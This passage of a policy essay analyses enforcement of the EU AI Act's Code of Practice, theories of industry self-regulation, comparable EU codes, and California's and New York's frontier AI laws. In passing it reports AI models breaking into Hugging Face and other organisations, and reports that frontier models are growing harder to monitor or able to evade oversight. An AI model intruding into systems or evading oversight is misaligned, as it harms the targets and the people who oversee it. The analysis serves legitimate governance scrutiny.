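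Pandit suggested checking whether companies were keeping their promises in the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. Pandit said regulators could specify what this involves, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the company has solved its safety problems. This would give the Code a useful role, because its promises about testing and development are specific while the Act's wording is general. The legal doubt would remain, since the Commission can fine companies for breaching the Act but not the Code.

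### Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's intrusions into three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the Office had judged that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

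Virkkunen disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin and said they dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August safety questions covered the same subjects, so she may have been describing the earlier letters rather than a new set. Either way, the Commission had moved from relying on what the two companies chose to share to making formal requests.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic a further set of questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions from a report by the news site Rapporteur.

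The November questions are more demanding than those in August. A company can answer a general question about security by sending its policies, but to explain what it changed after an incident, it has to admit that something had been wrong. The question about the number of incidents also tests whether the company's earlier reports were complete. But the Commission was still asking for basic facts about incidents four months after the companies had disclosed them, which is slow in a field where developers release new models every few weeks.

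### The call to verify companies' claims

The same month, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) published an open letter asking EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the Act and the Code. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with stronger measures where necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Their other main complaint was that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, such as those about computing use and evaluation results.

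Computing use is a good example of the problem. Suppose a company tells the AI Office that it trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Meta's model, this takes about 9 × 10^24 operations:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

The model is just under the 10^25 threshold, so the Act doesn't presume that it poses systemic risk. If the company really used 30 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.8 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal a false token count. To detect one, the Office would need training records or data from the computers used, and people who could interpret them.

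Evaluation results are easier to verify in principle, because officials can use Article 92 to access a model and repeat a test. Signatories must supply five sample answers for each test, which would help officials choose which tests to repeat. But a model can behave differently with different tools or instructions, so repeating a test fairly requires the company's full set-up and a lot of staff time.

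The letter was addressed to the European Council, which brings together the heads of the national governments, rather than to the Commission. Uuk mentions no reply from the Commission. In September, before the letter, a Commission spokesperson had said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The EU may have the legal powers it needs, but the letter was also about whether officials can find out if companies are telling the truth.

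### The enforcement record in December 2026

As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced any model evaluations under its new powers, formal findings that a provider broke the Act, or fines. It may have begun an evaluation without announcing it. Its acknowledgement that OpenAI missed a report is the closest thing to a finding, but it was not a formal decision and carried no penalty.

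Four months is a short time for this kind of enforcement. The Commission has to gather evidence and hear the company's side before it imposes a fine, and a court might overturn a rushed decision. The absence of fines is therefore weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to act. A lack of evaluations would be more worrying, because officials can learn something useful from testing a model even when they don't suspect a breach of the Code. Uuk wrote that information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act", though he also called them a necessary first step.

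There is also little evidence on whether the Commission treats signatories differently. It promised to focus on their adherence to the Code and suggested that they would get fewer requests. The only companies publicly known to have received questions about their incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the whole Code. They also had some of the most prominent incidents, so this does not show that signing brought them extra scrutiny.

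Meta is the best comparison because it refused to sign the Code and Borak lists it among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents. If the Commission keeps to its stated approach, Meta should have to answer at least as many questions as OpenAI and Anthropic, and explain its safety measures from scratch. The Commission has not said whether it has questioned Meta. If it published the names of the companies it questions and the number of requests each receives, outsiders could check whether signing makes the promised difference.

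## When does self-regulation displace law, and what happened to other codes?

Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether the Code will displace stricter rules. But economists and political scientists have studied voluntary rules in other industries for decades, and two other EU codes already operate alongside binding law.

### Why companies restrict themselves

Companies may restrict themselves because it costs less than the law they expect. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this idea in three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see this choice and decide whether to pay for a campaign for stricter rules. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. The firms then produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

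Suppose the drone companies in the earlier example make 75 decibels of noise over homes at night, and a campaign would lead to a legal limit of 55. Each decibel of reduction is worth €0.5 million to residents and costs the companies €1 million, so the law would be worth €10 million to residents and cost the companies €20 million. After paying €5 million for the campaign, residents would gain €5 million overall.

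Now suppose the companies pledge a limit of 65 decibels before the campaign starts. Residents gain €5 million in benefits without campaigning. They could still campaign for the other ten decibels, but that would cost €5 million, which is all the further reduction is worth to them, so they have no reason to. The companies spend €10 million instead of €20 million.

How strict the pledge has to be depends on the cost of campaigning:

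| Cost of a campaign | Weakest pledge that prevents it | Residents' gain |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 57 decibels | €9 million |
| €5 million | 65 decibels | €5 million |
| €8 million | 71 decibels | €2 million |
| €10 million or more | None needed | Nothing |

When campaigning is cheap for residents, the companies can pre-empt the law only by offering almost as much as it would require. In the full model, they may decide that this is too expensive. When campaigning is very expensive, residents don't campaign even if the companies offer nothing.

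Pre-emption doesn't necessarily leave the public worse off. In every row of the table, residents do as well as they would have by campaigning, and the companies save money. In the 1998 working paper behind their article, Maxwell and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions about how lobbying works, both sides do better under pre-emption than if they had lobbied against each other, partly because they avoid the cost of lobbying. But lobbying tends to produce weaker rules than would be best for society, and self-regulation can produce even weaker ones.

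The result also depends on the firms being unable to reverse their measures, for example because they have built them into their factories. If the drone companies had only made a pledge on paper, they could return to 75 decibels once parliament had turned to other matters, and residents would lose the benefit and have to find €5 million to start again.

Maxwell and colleagues used data from American factories to test one part of the theory, that firms regulate themselves more when the threat of regulation is greater. Membership in conservation groups served as a rough measure of that threat. Releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required the reductions. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. People who care about the environment might choose to live in cleaner states, so the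 researchers used a statistical method that allows for influence in both directions.

Although the reductions were voluntary, from 1987 a binding law required factories to report their releases of more than 400 chemicals, and the government published the figures. This made it much easier for campaigners to find out who was polluting.

### Do voluntary measures reduce support for a law?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether private regulation makes people stop asking for laws, in experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks, then described a voluntary measure and asked again.

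The researchers varied how much companies promised and how many took part. In one version, for example, companies promised to use 70% recycled content in their plastic containers, and in another 30%. Either all the companies in the industry joined or only half did.

Fairly modest measures reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, most strongly when the whole industry joined. Malhotra (2019) reports simulations of how often the supporters of regulation would prevail:

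| What the industry does | Supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% of cases |
| All companies adopt weak measures | 16% |
| All companies adopt strong measures | 4% |

Weak measures achieved about four-fifths of the reduction that strong ones did. This undermines the economic model's reassuring result that residents give up their campaign only if the pledge is good enough. People may accept a bad deal if they pay more attention to how many companies have joined than to what the companies have promised.

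The percentages come from simulations rather than real votes, so they are probably a poor guide to how often a law would fail. In a real campaign, activists would have time to attack a weak measure, and an industry's announcement might alert some people to a problem they hadn't noticed. The experiments are better evidence that attitudes shift than of how much legislation would change.

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, found that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. They modelled the interaction between firms, activists who organise boycotts, and a regulator. In their model, when a regulator is present, firms restrict themselves to pre-empt public rules, while activists boycott firms to make such rules more likely.

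### When a threat of law makes voluntary rules stricter

A more favourable view of voluntary rules is that the threat of legislation gets companies to do things they would otherwise refuse. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental agreements by two European industries. They found that the possibility of government intervention (the "shadow of hierarchy") prompted industry to regulate itself. But once the companies had pre-empted legislation, they carried out their promises under only weak pressure from government. The two industries also performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to their different market incentives.

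This fits the economic model, because in the drone example a more credible campaign also produces a stricter pledge. The outcome depends on whether the threat continues after the pledge.

A threat of law should make voluntary rules stricter if the authorities can still carry it out easily after companies have signed, and if outsiders can see whether the companies do what they promised. For example, if parliament passes a law that lets a minister impose the 55-decibel limit whenever public monitors record more than 65, the companies have a reason to stay under 65 every night. The Commission's power to replace the code with common rules is a threat of this kind, though officials must first find the code inadequate.

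Self-regulation should mainly displace law if the threat of legislation disappears once companies have signed. This is more likely when restarting legislation would take years, breaches are hard to detect, and an entire industry has joined a weak scheme that makes the problem look solved. Companies whose customers care about the issue may keep their promises anyway, but a regulator can't count on that.

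### The Code of Practice on Disinformation

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation is a useful comparison because it existed first without a law behind it and then with one. Platforms, advertisers and others set it up in 2018 and strengthened it in 2022. Twitter, now X, left in May 2023 (Daily Tribune, 2025).

The law behind the code is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU passed in 2022. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks from their services. X could leave the code, but it still has to follow the DSA, and *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists it among the companies under these stricter rules. The Commission added ChatGPT to this group, as a search engine, in August 2026.

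A code therefore didn't stop the EU from legislating. No one can know whether a law would have come sooner, or been stricter, without one.

In 2024 the Commission began turning the code into a code of conduct under the DSA. Independent auditors would then check every year whether platforms kept their commitments, and the Commission would use the code as a benchmark when judging whether they had done enough about risks. But signatories could choose which measures to accept, and before the change took effect, the platforms accepted far fewer of them. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares the average number that each service accepted:

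| Subject | Measures available | Accepted in 2022 | Accepted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 12 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Political advertising | 28 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Support for researchers | 14 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Tools and information for users | 25 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| All subjects | 132 | 76.8 | 52.8 |

The total fell by 31%. Microsoft made the largest cuts and reduced LinkedIn's measures from 99 to 47. Google dropped every fact-checking measure for its search engine and YouTube, arguing that they were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable".

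The prospect of audits was probably one reason. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it withdrew from several commitments, complaining that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. It also argued that fact-checking was out of proportion to its risks, although it had rated the risk from election misinformation as high in its own risk assessment. Politics may also have mattered. Two weeks before the Commission published the new commitments, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programmes in the United States.

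TikTok kept some fact-checking commitments, but only on condition that similar services did the same. The economic model has a similar problem, because each firm benefits if the others do enough to prevent a law. Firms that can't coordinate will therefore pre-empt legislation in fewer cases.

The practical loss is somewhat smaller than the figures suggest. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they don't allow such advertising, though Democracy Reporting International points out that they still have to enforce their bans. Most major platforms were also struggling to meet their fact-checking commitments in the first half of 2024, according to a European Digital Media Observatory study reported in Agence Europe's *EDMO doubts whether major platforms are really committed to EU Code*. Dropping commitments that platforms weren't keeping changes little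 for users, but it leaves auditors with less to check.

The Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the code on 13 February 2025, after the cuts. By then the number of signatories had risen from 40 to 42, so anyone judging the code by that number alone would have thought it was growing stronger.

The new code remains voluntary, and any signatory may withdraw (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025), so Democracy Reporting International, itself a signatory, goes too far in calling it "legally binding". The consequence of staying in the code did change on 1 July 2025. A platform that drops a measure still has to reduce its risks under the DSA and, in Democracy Reporting International's reading, must also show that its alternative works at least as well.

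It is less clear how well the arrangement works. EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers, complained in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms were abandoning commitments while still presenting themselves as signatories. But the network was examining reports on the second half of 2024, before the audits began. Platforms published their first reports under the new arrangement in March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). The platforms wrote these reports themselves, so the reports can't settle whether independent checks have improved the platforms' behaviour.

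The Commission is still recruiting signatories to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. The French group QuotaClimat joined at its invitation in October 2026 and was the first signatory to specialise in climate information, according to *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (Torrente, 2026). More campaign groups may help expose broken promises, but they can't replace the commitments platforms have withdrawn.

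### The code on labelling AI-generated content

The labelling code, formally the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, was based on a statute from the start. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use the systems must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

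Independent experts wrote this code too. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026) lists consultations on two drafts before the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. The adequacy assessments followed in early July, less than four weeks before the duties began.

Signing the labelling code has much the same legal effect as signing the general-purpose Code, but it saves signatories more trouble. According to Morais Leitão, an organisation that hasn't signed the labelling code may have to justify its methods separately to various authorities. A general-purpose model provider deals only with the Commission.

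The code had 266 signatories by November, many more than the general-purpose Code, partly because organisations that only use AI systems can sign it. It has one section for them and another for providers. A signatory can choose a section but not individual commitments within it, so it can't do what LinkedIn did and drop inconvenient measures one at a time.

There is little evidence yet about compliance. For systems already on the market before August 2026, the duty to mark content began only on 2 December. The statute also leaves important details open, since it requires marks to be "robust" only as far as is technically feasible, taking costs into account. If a code accepted a mark that disappears whenever someone takes a screenshot, for example, it could make the legal duty much less useful even though the law had not changed.

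The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, has no comparable statute behind it. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A company that broke this promise would not be breaching a matching federal duty, as it might under Article 50. Such agreements may also result from weak prospects for a law rather than cause them. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may use voluntary agreements when political opposition rules out binding measures.

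### Four points at which displacement can occur

Voluntary rules can displace stricter ones when legislators are passing a law, when someone specifies what its general terms require, when officials enforce it, and when legislators consider the next law.

Most of the research is about the stage at which a law is passed. The best evidence of displacement at that stage would be a serious proposal that legislators abandoned because the industry had promised to act. Showing only that they abandoned it after the promise proves little, because the proposal might have failed anyway.

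If parliament passes a law that requires only an "adequate" limit on noise, the companies can still get 65 decibels written into the code that explains the law. Opposing them may be harder by then, because residents need someone who understands acoustics and can attend months of drafting meetings, and newspapers have probably lost interest. As in the table of drone pledges, the companies can offer less when opposing them is harder. One would detect displacement here by comparing the code with what the statute could reasonably require and asking why the drafters chose the weaker option.

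Companies may also join voluntary schemes to reduce inspections and penalties (Innes and Sam 2008). Inspecting careful companies less often can be sensible, provided that officials have checked that they are careful. But if noise inspectors visited only companies outside the code, a member could exceed even 65 decibels for months. The code would also displace the law if inspectors visited a member, found it following the code but breaking the law, and took no action.

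The code's effect on the next law may be the hardest to detect. Suppose that five years later, better motors make a limit of 50 decibels affordable. The companies argue that they all follow the code and have designed their fleets around it, and legislators leave the law unchanged. There might be no abandoned bill to study, because nobody would have introduced one.

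## Does the Code avoid pre-emption or repeat it inside the law?

The AI Act set the duties for general-purpose models before the experts began drafting the Code, so the Code did not stop the EU from passing a law on them. There is a stronger case that the Code displaced stricter rules afterwards, when it filled in the Act's vague duties and became the standard for enforcing them. The Code could also make stricter laws less likely in future, though the clearest known attempt to use it that way, in California, failed.

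### Passing the law

Parliament and the Council legislated before the Code was written, whereas in the usual form of pre-emption companies make a promise and legislators drop their bill. The AI Act binds every provider and lets the Commission fine them, so Meta has to explain its risk management to the AI Office even though it refused to sign the Code. If codes had replaced the duties, as France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023, a company in Meta's position would have had to provide little more than a model card.

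That proposal also gives critics their best argument at this stage. Some of the main supporters of codes wanted them instead of binding rules for models, and lawmakers accepted codes while dropping stricter ideas, including Parliament's proposed duty on every provider to deal with foreseeable risks and the Spanish presidency's plan for outside tests. The presidency removed the tests from its draft in the same six weeks that it added a presumption of conformity for companies that followed a code.

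The timing suggests that codes displaced the tests but doesn't prove it. France and Germany already disliked binding rules for models and might have forced the same cuts even if nobody had thought of a code. Negotiators later removed the presumption of conformity without bringing back the outside tests, so they probably hadn't simply traded one for the other. At this stage codes displaced the tests only partly, if at all, and the Code's drafters later restored the outside tests in a weaker form.

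### Specifying what the law requires

Because the Act's rules for models are vague, much of what Article 55 means in practice comes from the Code, which companies could refuse to sign. One of the Code's co-chairs has conceded that the final version reflected the red lines of all the key players. A large company that objected to the Code could deprive it of much of its value by not signing, whereas it would have to obey a statute despite its objections.

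Loss of control is an example of what this can leave out. The Code makes it one of the four mandatory risks and lists a model's ability to evade human oversight as a source of that risk. But Gardhouse and colleagues found little concrete guidance on reducing it. The Code briefly mentions making a model's reasoning transparent but does not discuss emergency stops or specific methods for overseeing AI agents. It lists some safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them and monitor incidents, but makes none of them compulsory.

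A regulator could reasonably read the duty to mitigate systemic risks as requiring a company to have a tested way to shut down every agent running on its own computers. Alder, the invented signatory, could follow the Code without one if it could justify its other safeguards as appropriate.

This omission has a reasonable defence, much of which comes from Gardhouse and colleagues. Someone has to specify in advance when to use an emergency stop, but agents act in situations that nobody foresaw. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none if the agent has already published a password. A rigid rule written in 2025 might have forced companies to install something that doesn't work. The flexible wording suited the companies, but it may also have been the better choice.

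### Who answers for the text

Independent experts wrote the Code and could overrule the companies, so it doesn't fit well under self-regulation, the heading Gardhouse and colleagues use for it. The realistic alternatives gave industry a larger role. Companies and their associations prepared the codes of conduct under the EU's data protection law and the Digital Services Act. European standards bodies work by consensus, and the members of the bodies' AI committee come largely from industry, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

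A standard would not necessarily have been more precise, either. According to the same article, the standard on accuracy for high-risk systems covers metrics and methods but sets no minimum accuracy that a system must reach to be sold. If a harmonised standard had replaced the Code, industry would probably have had more influence over the text, and companies following the standard would also have gained a presumption of conformity.

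The Commission's adequacy assessment also gives the Code some public authority. The co-chair who conceded the point about red lines regards the support of experts, companies, the Commission and national governments as a fairly solid basis for the Code's legitimacy, but he admits that accountability is unclear. There was no formal vote on the text, and no single party controlled all of the drafting, signing and approval.

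Suppose a citizen thinks it was wrong to let each company set its own risk tiers. The independent experts can say that the Commission found the text adequate, the Commission can say that the experts wrote it, and national governments can say that their representatives only assessed the finished version. If the Commission had written the same rule in an implementing act, it would have been responsible for the wording, and a committee of member states would have voted on it.

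This makes the complaints about companies' privileged access to the drafting more serious. Lobbyists also meet legislators in private, but legislators then have to vote in public, and voters can remove them.

The next revision may be better in this respect, because the Act's other bodies are now operating. Uuk reports that the Advisory Forum, which represents outside interests, elected two co-chairs in November 2026. One is from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, the digital rights group that criticised the third draft's treatment of discrimination, and the other is from a Portuguese AI company. The Forum can only advise, but civil society had no comparable body when the experts were drafting the Code in 2024.

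Critics and supporters agree that the Code cannot change the Act. The Court of Justice could read Article 55 more strictly than the experts who drafted the Code did, and so could the Commission, subject to the Court. Either could decide, for example, that mitigating loss of control requires an emergency stop. However, a company that had followed the Code would argue that punishing it was unfair because the Commission had called the Code adequate, and a court might well reduce the fine. A stricter reading is therefore easier to apply to future conduct, once the Commission has warned companies about it.

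### External evaluation under three arrangements

Testing by outsiders is a useful measure for comparing the Code with its alternatives, because the Code requires it and the Act does not. In a hypothetical year, ten companies whose models pose systemic risk each release four models, for a total of 40. Each company releases one flagship that is more capable than anything it has released before, plus three smaller models that count as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. This example assumes that there are enough qualified evaluators for all 40 models.

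Without a code or common rules from the Commission, the companies would have only the Act to follow. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, but their own staff can do this. The Act's recitals mention independent external testing only as an option. Some companies would still hire outside testers to reassure customers. If four companies each hired them for its flagship model, outsiders would test 4 of the 40 models.

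If eight of the ten companies sign the Code, outsiders test those companies' eight flagship models. The other two companies have to show that their own methods are adequate, and the Commission might persuade them to bring in outsiders too. None of the 30 smaller models needs an outside test.

Common rules would bind all ten companies, but the number of models tested by outsiders would depend on the exceptions. Outsiders would test ten models if the Commission copied the Code's exception for similar models, and all 40 if it allowed no exceptions.

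| Arrangement | Flagships tested by outsiders | Smaller models tested by outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code, four companies volunteer | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The Code, eight companies sign | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Common rules with the Code's exception | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Common rules without exceptions | 10 | 30 | 40 |

In this example, making the requirement binding adds two evaluations, while removing the exception adds thirty. The numbers are invented, but exceptions will matter more than whether the requirement is voluntary whenever most developers sign and release many smaller models. If only two of the ten companies had signed, making the requirement binding would matter much more.

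The Commission probably would not have written the strictest version of the rules. Qualified evaluators are scarce, which would have been a good reason for exceptions. Member states would also have voted on the rules, including the three that opposed binding duties for models in 2023.

There is also a legal obstacle, because an implementing act can specify how companies carry out their duties under a law but can't add new ones. A company could argue that compulsory outside testing is a new duty, because Parliament and the Council left it out of the Act. The Commission could reply that it was only specifying what a state-of-the-art evaluation involves. Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has little legal force while the Code is voluntary, but it could be a serious argument in court against common rules.

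A voluntary text can therefore contain a measure that might not survive in a binding one. The Code probably led to more external testing than the Act alone would have, and possibly to nearly as much as realistic common rules would have. But the exception could make it harder to require more testing later, because an official who wants outsiders to test one of the 30 smaller models would have to explain why an exception in a Code that the Commission found adequate isn't good enough.

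### Enforcing the law

The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and this could turn the Code into a ceiling. Officials with little time would check that a company had carried out the Code's measures, but not whether the Act required more. A company that had planned to do more might then decide that the extra work wasn't worth the money.

The Code's flexibility makes this worse. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that letting providers choose "appropriate" measures leads to differing interpretations and complicates enforcement. If a company can adhere by doing what it considers appropriate, an official who checks only adherence may learn little about whether the risk is acceptable.

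The open letter to EU leaders contains a similar complaint about companies' own declarations. The two criticisms are not fully independent, though, because Gardhouse and Oueslati both work at The Future Society, one of the three organisations behind the letter.

However, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, and the Commission keeps all its powers over signatories. Because the Code refers to the state of the art, some of its requirements should also become stricter as methods improve.

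The Code may also raise standards among companies that would otherwise do the least, because officials will compare non-signatories such as Cedar with companies that signed. As Harshvardhan Pandit suggested, it gives officials specific promises to check after an incident.

The Commission's recent behaviour somewhat supports this view. In November it asked two full signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, what they had changed after their incidents. It would have had less reason to ask if it treated the Code as the upper limit on what signatories must do.

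But those incidents had made headlines around the world, and members of Parliament were complaining. The Code is more likely to act as a ceiling on what the Commission demands when a case draws little attention. If Birch sets a lenient risk tier and nothing goes wrong, there is no incident to report and no public pressure to look beyond the Code. The Commission is not publicly known to have demanded more than the Code requires from a signatory that had fully followed it.

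### From a voluntary code to binding rules

In July 2026, lawmakers removed general validity, a possible way to extend a successful code to companies that had refused to sign. They do not appear to have removed the power to adopt common rules, because recital 41 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* does not list Article 56(9).

If the Code works badly, the Commission can declare it inadequate and impose binding rules on everyone. Oddly, the Commission can't extend the Code to Meta even if it works well for its signatories.

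The loss of general validity may not matter much, since the Commission never used its power to grant it. Removing it could even make the next version of the Code stricter, because companies may accept stricter commitments if they know the text can't become compulsory later. Platforms cut their commitments on disinformation before a voluntary code acquired more legal weight, and AI developers might have done the same.

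This is plausible, but companies now also have less to lose by refusing to sign. Giving the Code general validity could have imposed it on Meta without Meta's consent and without penalising the companies that had cooperated.

The remaining route is common rules, which the Commission can now adopt only by reversing its finding that the Code is adequate. It could do so without admitting a mistake by arguing that the Code was adequate for the models of 2025 but not for agents that break into other companies' systems.

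Even so, a reversal would be difficult. Signatories would lose their accepted way of showing compliance, and the companies that had cooperated most would have the best reason to complain. Officials who had spent years defending the Code would also have to explain why it no longer worked. Before the Code was finished, the Commission could threaten common rules with little to lose. Now it would have to set the Code aside first, so companies have less reason to believe the threat.

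The Commission might reduce the drawbacks of an inadequacy finding by limiting it to the Safety and Security chapter. The Act does not expressly provide for this, but the Commission already accepts signatures chapter by chapter, so judging the chapters separately would be consistent with that practice. During the next revision, it could also threaten to find the old text inadequate if companies reject a stricter one. This would keep some pressure on companies without requiring the Commission to write the rules itself.

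### The 2026 delay and the rules it left alone

When lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, they postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept those for general-purpose models on schedule. Under the simple theory of pre-emption, lawmakers would be expected to do the opposite, because it was general-purpose models that had a voluntary code that could have served as an excuse for delay.

The reasons for the postponement suggest that the Code may have protected the rules for models. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposal (2025), the European Commission said that standards and guidance for high-risk systems were missing and that member states had been slow to designate authorities. It described the duties for general-purpose models as "already applicable" and listed the Code among the measures that made the rules clearer.

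Companies had been asking the EU to pause the Act, and a lack of guidance was one of their better arguments. Without the Code, developers could have argued that they didn't know what Article 55 required, and lawmakers might have given them more time as well.

Other factors could also explain the difference. The duties for models had applied since August 2025, and suspending a law in force is harder than postponing one that hasn't started. The Commission also enforces them itself, so it did not have to wait for 27 governments to set up authorities. The Code's role is therefore an inference, but the amendments are evidence against the claim that a voluntary code makes legislators relax binding rules.

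The amendments to the Act are weaker evidence that the Code has no effect on future laws. Lawmakers added no stricter duties for models, but they were unlikely to do so in a package meant to simplify the Act.

### OpenAI's letter to California

The clearest attempt to use the Code against binding rules took place outside the EU. On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, while the state legislature was considering a bill on frontier AI. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the Code or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency.

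Lehane argued that separate state rules would largely duplicate the Code, which already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. He said national bodies could run tests that a state could not, especially those that need access to sensitive information. He also argued that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese developers ignored them. OpenAI (2025) published the proposal the next day and warned of a "patchwork" of state laws.

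A company shouldn't have to write two reports about the same test just because two governments want different headings, but California could have solved that by accepting a copy of the European report. OpenAI asked for much more, because under its proposal signing the Code would itself count as compliance.

If California had accepted the proposal, signing a voluntary European code would have had a stronger legal effect there than in Europe. California would also have depended on officials in Brussels to notice problems, because companies send their full safety reports to the AI Office in confidence.

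### What California enacted

California did not accept the proposal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, does not mention the Code. It lets federal rules replace the state's own only for reporting critical safety incidents. The state must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer then has to meet those standards, not just sign a commitment to them, and breaks California law if it fails to.

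The bill did become weaker in another respect. The final law omits a requirement for annual third-party audits from 2030, which was in an earlier version according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. OpenAI's letter did not mention audits, and there is no public evidence that it caused this change.

The California legislature concluded the opposite of what pre-emption theory would predict. In the law's findings, it acknowledged that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough and that reporting had to be mandatory. The companies' voluntary practice gave legislators a model to copy and evidence that it was feasible.

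Anthropic made a similar argument when it endorsed the bill. *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* (Willing, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. Anthropic also warned that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A company that already pays for such programmes has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for them too.

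OpenAI's position had changed by August 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company praised the California law and asked the state to strengthen it, including by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI still wanted states to adopt compatible rules that could become a national standard, but it no longer seemed to be asking California to accept a signature on the Code in place of compliance with state law.

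### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, closely follows California's law on frontier models and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too allows designated federal rules to replace only the incident-reporting duty, and it gives no credit for signing the Code.

| | The EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
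| Publication of the safety framework | A summary, only where necessary | Required for large developers, with redactions | Required for large developers, with redactions |
| Testing by outsiders | Required, with exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
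| Breaking one's own safety framework | Not in itself an offence under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The voluntary Code is stricter about outside testing than either state law, but the state laws require developers to publish much more. Unlike the AI Act, they also penalise a large developer directly for breaking its own framework. If Alder's framework ruled out releasing a model that can hack a well-defended network unaided, and Alder released one anyway, California's attorney general could sue Alder for breaking the framework. In Europe, the Commission would have to show that Alder had breached the Act.

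The drawback is that a company can protect itself by writing a vaguer framework. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any particular test, so it is unclear how much testing is needed. The penalties are also small for a company that earns billions, and far below the AI Act's maximum fines.

New York's first version was much tougher. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it required large developers to commission an annual independent audit and banned them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators removed both provisions and a section protecting employees who report safety concerns, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss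 of the audits to negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

New York replaced stricter rules with weaker ones, but the EU Code does not seem to have been the cause. Most of the changes matched the law to California's, which is also binding. Calls for consistent rules can therefore weaken a law without any voluntary code, if legislators choose the less demanding version as the common standard.

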